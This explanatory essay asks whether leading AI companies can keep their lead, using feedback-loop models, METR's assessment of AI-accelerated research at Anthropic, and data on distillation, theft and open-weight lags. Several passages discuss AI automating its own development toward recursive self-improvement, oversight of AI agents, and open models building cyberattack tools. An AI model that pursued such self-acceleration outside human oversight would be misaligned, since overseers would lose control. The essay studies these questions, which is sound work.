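Newman argues that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead through ordinary business success. AI tools were too weak until recently to make much difference to research, so they can't explain why these two companies had outperformed the others for several years. In his account, a strong founding team, a well-positioned product and some luck produce an early success, which attracts people and money that help produce the next one.

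He attributes the failures mostly to management. Google was surprised when OpenAI turned Google's inventions into a popular product, and its many existing businesses hindered its response. Meta suffered from internal dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership. xAI had plenty of computers but kept losing important staff. All three could spend billions of dollars on a model, so a shortage of money can't have held them back.

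This account is plausible, but it is easier to give in hindsight than to use for prediction. In the second quarter of 2026, Newman wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors would find it very hard to catch up. By November, Google's best model was close behind OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index, and xAI's successor was the fastest-growing software supplier in Ramp's data. Neither has overtaken the two leaders, but the gap in management that Newman described evidently wasn't permanent.

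Newman's argument also implies no special advantage for the company that was first. Anthropic came from behind. OpenAI, after its early success, spread its attention over video, wearable devices, shopping agents and a failed social network. Lieberman and Montgomery list complacency among the usual dangers for pioneers. Newman expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep overtaking each other, with at least one of them in the lead for the next few years.

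### When does an economic lead keep growing?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, models several of these loops mathematically. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The model describes two competing economies, not companies, and assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly.

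Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Both are in logarithms, so zero means that the two sides are equal. After the initial head start has ended, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

yearly change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Normally λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, because knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. With λ₁ at −0.14, a gap in quality would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The number β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The lead grows if

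βρ > λ₁λ₂,

which means that the loop between quality and use is stronger than the forces that close the two gaps.

Suppose both gaps close by themselves at 20% a year, so that λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the lead eventually shrinks at about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead eventually grows at about 10% a year. The size of the head start affects how large the gap is at any moment, but not whether it closes, because the condition doesn't include it.

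Once hardware is scarce, a different loop matters. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses AI more widely and learns more from it. Let μ measure how strongly extra income increases the hardware gap, and let λ₃ be the rate at which that gap changes by itself. If investment responds quickly, the lead can grow when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

With λ₁ and λ₃ both at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, this happens when β is above 0.2. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader, even though it also slows the leader down. Finally, λ₁ may be positive, which means better AI directly speeds up further AI development. In that case, the lead grows even if the commercial loops are weak.

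Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in about 20% of runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed this share. In 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these, 1,942 involved AI that improved itself, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depended on the feedback loop between quality and use. The newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time of about ten years for the self-improving cases and 14.5 years for the others.

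The 20% figure depends on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so it doesn't estimate how likely leads are to disappear. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had self-improving AI by assumption. In the remaining 1,500 or so runs, the figures imply that the lead disappeared in a little over half, and that the commercial loops produced a hundredfold gap in only about one in eighteen. These shares also rest on guesses, because β and ρ could take any value from zero to one and Sytsma acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent.

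Sytsma concludes that economic dominance is possible without self-improving AI, but not inevitable, even with a head start. Followers should act early and watch how strong the feedback is, not only how large the gap is. In the simulations, the follower's strongest policy was to hold back both the leader's research and its hardware. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, this policy still worked in 93% of the commercial cases, but in only 12% of the cases with self-improving AI.

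Two companies in the same country probably have weaker commercial loops than two rival economies. They hire from the same pool of researchers, rent computers from the same suppliers and often sell to the same customers, which should help the follower catch up. But a company can spend a much larger share of its income on chips than a country can, so the hardware loop might be stronger.

Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that ρ is high for AI companies, since businesses quickly start paying for a better product. In Sytsma's equations, a high ρ strengthens the loop for whichever side is ahead. But if a competitor releases a better model and *x* changes sign, businesses' willingness to try something new starts to hurt the old leader.

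## Does better AI help its owner build the next model faster?

Nearly all the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations involved AI that improved itself. If better models speed up research, the company that has them can build its next model faster. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators examine how strong this effect is, and OpenAI published measurements of its own progress.

### What models do in AI research

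Each round of AI-assisted research begins with an idea, such as a new way to choose training data. Somebody writes the code to test it, the company's chips run the experiment, and researchers study the results and decide whether to use the idea in the next large training run. If the resulting model is better at this work, the next round should go faster.

So far, models have helped most with writing code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. According to Kwa (2026), the figure was 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

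People still make most of the important choices. In April, Anthropic said the speed-up was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. By autumn, AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Experiments also take time to run, however quickly AI writes the code. Suppose the code takes two days to write and the experiment then uses all the available chips for seven days. If a model writes the code in an hour, the job takes just over seven days instead of nine. To run more experiments at once, the company needs more chips.

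Thomas Kwa works at METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, but his estimate of what the extra code is worth is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Let *M* be the increase in code and β the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If nothing else in the job speeds up, a standard economic formula gives

increase in a researcher's output = *M*ᵝ.

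With *M* at 8 and β at one half, researchers get 2.8 times as much done. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, and correcting for that would lower the estimate to about two.

Faster researchers still share a limited supply of chips. Kwa therefore uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

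speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what exactly the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That trial used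 much weaker models, so it is weak evidence about today's speed-up, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

### When does the loop keep accelerating?

Forethought uses a simple model in which the result depends on a number called *r*. In the model, AI does all the research, and each time the total research effort so far doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. Software quality here means how much a company can get out of the same chips. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but the next improvement is harder to find.

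If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of quality takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before (2 to the power 1/*r*). The AI can now do twice as much research per month, so the doubling takes 1.59/2, or 79%, as long. If *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much research, and therefore 26% longer than the last one. Starting from a doubling time of twelve months:

| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.75 |
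|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 15.1 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 19.0 months |
| Fourth | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 30.2 months |

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.5, the doubling times add up to less than five years no matter how many doublings there are, so *r* would have to fall at some point. If *r* is 0.75, five doublings take more than eight years. In that case AI researchers are still useful, but they don't set off runaway acceleration.

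The model leaves out the supply of chips for experiments. It also assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers, which it hasn't. To estimate *r* for a real company, outsiders would need to know how fast its methods are improving and how much research went into them. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of progress in its algorithms, but Anthropic didn't allow it to publish them.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

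Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. That trend had risen by 13.6 points a year, so the new model reached its score about five months earlier than expected from the trend.

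How much this changes the trend depends on where the faster period begins. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure depends almost entirely on two models that came out two months apart.

Anthropic credited human research for the jump and gave no details. The jump could also be a one-off gain, for example from training a much larger model than before. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the old trend. Internal access to Mythos had evidently not transformed the next release, though nine days is a short gap and Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos.

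### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes their conclusions and how much of the evidence they could publish.

METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis but no payment. It depends on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

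The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the evaluators dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This measures the feedback loop better than release dates do, because a model can help with research months before the public sees it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

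In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the early speed-up in late 2025.

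A company's progress can double in speed without help from AI systems doing research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before they answer. AI could do much less research then than it can now. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new doubling is in addition to that earlier speedup, but it could have a similar cause. To show that AI caused the new doubling, METR needed evidence from inside the company, most of which readers can't see.

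Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks, forecasts, and the estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

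METR disclosed two other reasons for caution. It might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

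The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

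### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's evidence is about pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models to give AI companies a common measure for safety standards, even though the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 2.7 equally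 likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematics.

According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. The total drop from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76 was about 0.15, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Almost all of that 0.15 came after GPT-5.2. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another wave of pre-training improvements could come as soon as 2027.

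This is good evidence that OpenAI's pre-training sped up in 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup, since larger training runs or human ideas would also lower the loss. The measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which is why the curve was flat in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's models improved greatly.

The curve itself is also open to doubt. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal source code and admits that the test data are limited. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can shift the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

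### Will the acceleration continue?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues from METR's assessment that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from two sources of progress, larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half and training runs grow no faster than before, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so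 she estimates that labour must increase roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. Researchers should speed up further as models improve, and she says that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

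Cotra's arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. If it took ten times as much labour to double the pace, adding labour has only a weak effect. In her model, doubling the pace of finding methods again would take four times as much labour, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. AI would have to multiply researchers' output faster and faster to keep the acceleration going. It might, but neither a doubling over one year nor a single average growth rate since October 2025 shows that it will.

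Experts also disagree about how many times more labour a doubling requires. Greenblatt's rule implies 3.5, Cotra says about ten, and Anthropic suggested about 40 in the spring. If Anthropic was right, the reported gains in labour are too small to explain METR's result, and something else must have contributed.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for a loop in which AI helps improve AI, but friction removes much of the gain. Two sources of friction are the wait for experiments and the need for data. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, so companies can't easily produce thousands of training examples of good research judgment.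 Faster coding also doesn't increase the supply of good text for pre-training.

Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a much longer wait than Cotra's extrapolation implies. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that progress needs several inputs together, such as research labour, data and compute for experiments, so a huge increase in one achieves little until the others catch up.

But people who expected friction have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding deserves some weight because METR saw Anthropic's internal analysis, but it is hard to assess while the details of the bottlenecks remain secret.

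It may also become harder to tell who is right, because models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests in the AECI. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Current evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic, probably with AI as a major cause. The pace will keep doubling only if *r* is above one after allowing for the shortage of chips, and no published evidence settles whether it is.

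### Does the loop lengthen the leader's advantage?

Even if a model greatly speeds up its owner's work on the next one, the leader stays the same number of months ahead if the follower gets the same boost on reaching the same stage. This changes if the leader releases the model. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, both companies advance one unit a month, and a new model doubles its owner's speed.

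If the leader releases its model immediately and the follower can use it equally well for research, both companies double their speed on the same day. The gap is still four units, but that is now only a two-month lead. If the leader keeps the model private for two months first, the gap grows to six units, a three-month lead. Private use therefore helps preserve the lead, but in this example never makes it longer than the original four months.

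The follower falls further behind in time only if it gets a smaller boost than the leader did from an equally good model. Some of METR's figures seem to suggest this is happening. The acceleration was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its competitors, but METR says it's also possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

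Most of the other evidence suggests that the leading companies sped up by similar amounts. Before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. OpenAI's loss then fell sharply during the same year that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. The two curves can't show which company is ahead unless both measure the loss on the same data in the same way.

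The rankings are probably better evidence. If Anthropic had made two years' worth of progress in one year while OpenAI continued at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained a year on OpenAI. But in November the two companies' best public models were only weeks apart, and before that month's releases OpenAI's was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index. Unless OpenAI started far ahead, it must have sped up almost as much as Anthropic. The unreleased models might be further apart, but outsiders have no good evidence of that.

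Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute, and gives Anthropic's own figures. If OpenAI and Google reported AI's share of their research and their compute allocation in the same way, it would be much easier to see whether AI speeds up the development of the next model more at one company than at another.

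The allocation of compute could become the most important difference. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models on roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That makes it hard for an outsider to match a frontier lab's research just by buying access to its best model. The differences in compute between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much smaller because all three have large fleets, but those differences may matter more as AI does more of the work.

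Suppose one company has twice as much research compute as another, and equally good staff and models. While people do the labour, Greenblatt's rule implies that the extra compute helps only with experiments and makes the company's research about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45). Work that took it six months would take the other company about eight. If AI did all the labour, the company could also run twice as many AI researchers, and its research would go twice as fast, so six months of its work would take the other company a year. Newman estimated that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. That difference would matter a great deal if AI did all the labour, provided that OpenAI used the extra chips for research rather than to serve customers.

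## How do followers catch up?

A company with less compute than the leader can keep up if it gets part of the leader's work for free. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) releases models that are only months behind Anthropic's.

### Papers, staff and proof that something works

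A company that reads about a successful method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind it. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives the best-known example. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Leaders can respond by publishing less. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, and Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because it might have helped other developers.

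Secrecy works less well once outsiders have seen the result. Epoch AI points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information about it. Knowing that something is possible helps because a company can then concentrate on one promising idea instead of spreading its money over many doubtful ones. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after o1. The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* compares this to the atomic bomb, which other countries were bound to want once the United States had one. A leader can't keep this kind of knowledge from competitors while selling the product, because selling it reveals the achievement.

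Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge of what failed, which papers often leave out. The leader can try to keep them by paying more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. But staff move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, while many others have left universities for the richest labs.

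Epoch AI doubts that any of this makes up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't simply copy what the leaders have found. The leader can also learn from its followers. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

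### Copying the model itself

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a follower can skip pre-training, which saves time and a large part of the cost. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. A leader can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop other companies from publishing theirs, and companies often change their minds about whether to publish. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and the company later moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after seeing the success of R1.

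Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower needs only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

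Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for one narrow skill, and they also depend on the size of the new model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A distilled model may also do better on well-known tests than on other work, and it probably still needs reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

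The leader can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses, and hide the model's reasoning so that outsiders see only the final answer. These measures make distillation harder but do not stop it. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, calls it "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

Theft could save a follower the most work, since stolen weights would give it a finished model without training. It would still need chips to run the model, and its own researchers to build the next one. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier targets than government facilities that hold nuclear secrets, because AI models sit in networked, privately owned data centres. They mention one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect that others may have gone unnoticed. That is too little evidence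 to estimate how much followers have gained from theft. Companies could defend themselves with better security, but may neglect it when they are in a hurry.

### Measuring the gap

Most measurements of how far followers lag compare open-weight models with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer or its partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

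Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Comparing models on their release dates is fairer. By that measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

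The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports an October comparison on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with a score of 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between GPT-5.4, a March model that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model that scored 162. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

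In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones on its own hacking tests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks against a company network it matched only one that was almost seven months old. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

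These are all backward-looking gaps, a term that *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* uses for how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is what matters to a company trying to catch up. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

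Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's data on the length of tasks they can complete half the time. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Since 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, open models are 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months behind. But the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, so if that pace continues, they should reach the present closed level in 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months.

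A much larger estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exams and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

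CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

| Published | Source | Field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
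| May 2026 | NIST | Five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 3 months |

### Is the gap shrinking?

Whether the gap between open models and the frontier appears to be shrinking or growing depends heavily on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Open models improved a lot in the month between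 those two releases, so a trend that starts just before that improvement looks very different from one that starts just after.

In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim of a shrinking gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They conclude that the time halves with every era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

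That is only three data points, and the result depends on which model is chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out about two weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Open models needed six months to pass it, so with GPT-5.2 the catch-up time fell by less than a third instead of almost half.

On general tests, the evidence fits a roughly steady gap of three or four months better than a clear widening or narrowing. METR found that the whole field had sped up, so followers must have sped up about as much as the leaders. A steady time lag should therefore now mean a wider gap in points. The average gap measured by Epoch AI did grow, from seven points to eight, but that change is too small to prove much.

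### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers know the public tests and can train their models on similar questions. On tests that DeepSeek selected for its technical report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, measured a gap of eight months. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar difference in a larger set of tests, with gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

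Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty settings may lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics test, which could have helped its models.

Even a private test is more clearly defined than most paid work. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's jobs, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Closed labs may also be able to train directly on feedback from their many users, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies as a technical area they could dominate.

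Comparing release dates also misses the time a leader holds a finished model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If Anthropic also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the true lag in December would be 207 days instead of 93. Moonshot presumably needed some time for testing too, so 207 days is probably too high.

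### Can a follower skip the expensive steps?

In Parker Whitfill's account, a follower that uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build its next model ends up in the lead. That seems too strong, because OpenAI can also use GPT-8 and probably had it first. But the follower could benefit without overtaking OpenAI. If it worked as fast as OpenAI and could use GPT-8 from the day OpenAI finished it, the two companies would complete their next models at the same time, and the follower would have spent far less.

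A slower follower benefits too. Suppose a leader and a follower both have an eighth-generation model today. The leader needs six months to build each new generation, and the follower, which has fewer chips, needs nine. Whenever the follower starts a new model, it uses the best model it can get, its own or the leader's, and aims one generation higher. The table gives the month in which each company finishes.

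| Generation | Leader | Follower, using only its own models | Follower, if the leader releases at once | Follower, if the leader waits four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 11 | 18 | 27 | skipped | 27 |
| 12 | 24 | 36 | 27 | 36 |
| 13 | 30 | 45 | 36 | skipped |
| 14 | 36 | 54 | skipped | 45 |
| 15 | 42 | 63 | 45 | 54 |

On its own, the follower falls three months further behind with every generation and is 21 months late by the fifteenth. If the leader releases every model immediately, the follower skips every third generation and is never more than six months late. If the leader waits four months before each release, the follower's delay settles at nine to twelve months. Waiting gives the leader a longer lead, but the follower still stays much closer than it would alone.

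The example favors the follower because it assumes that buying access to a model is as good as owning it. A leader could ban competitors from using its model for AI research, though Anthropic's experience with fraudulent accounts suggests this would be hard to enforce. It could also limit how much any outsider uses the model, or sell only its second-best model, as Kokotajlo expects. But if another company released an equally good model after a month, the remaining three months of waiting would achieve nothing.

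Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, giving security as its reason. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar one, and they found more than 10,000. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Followers had needed about five months from the announcement of Mythos to reach this capability.

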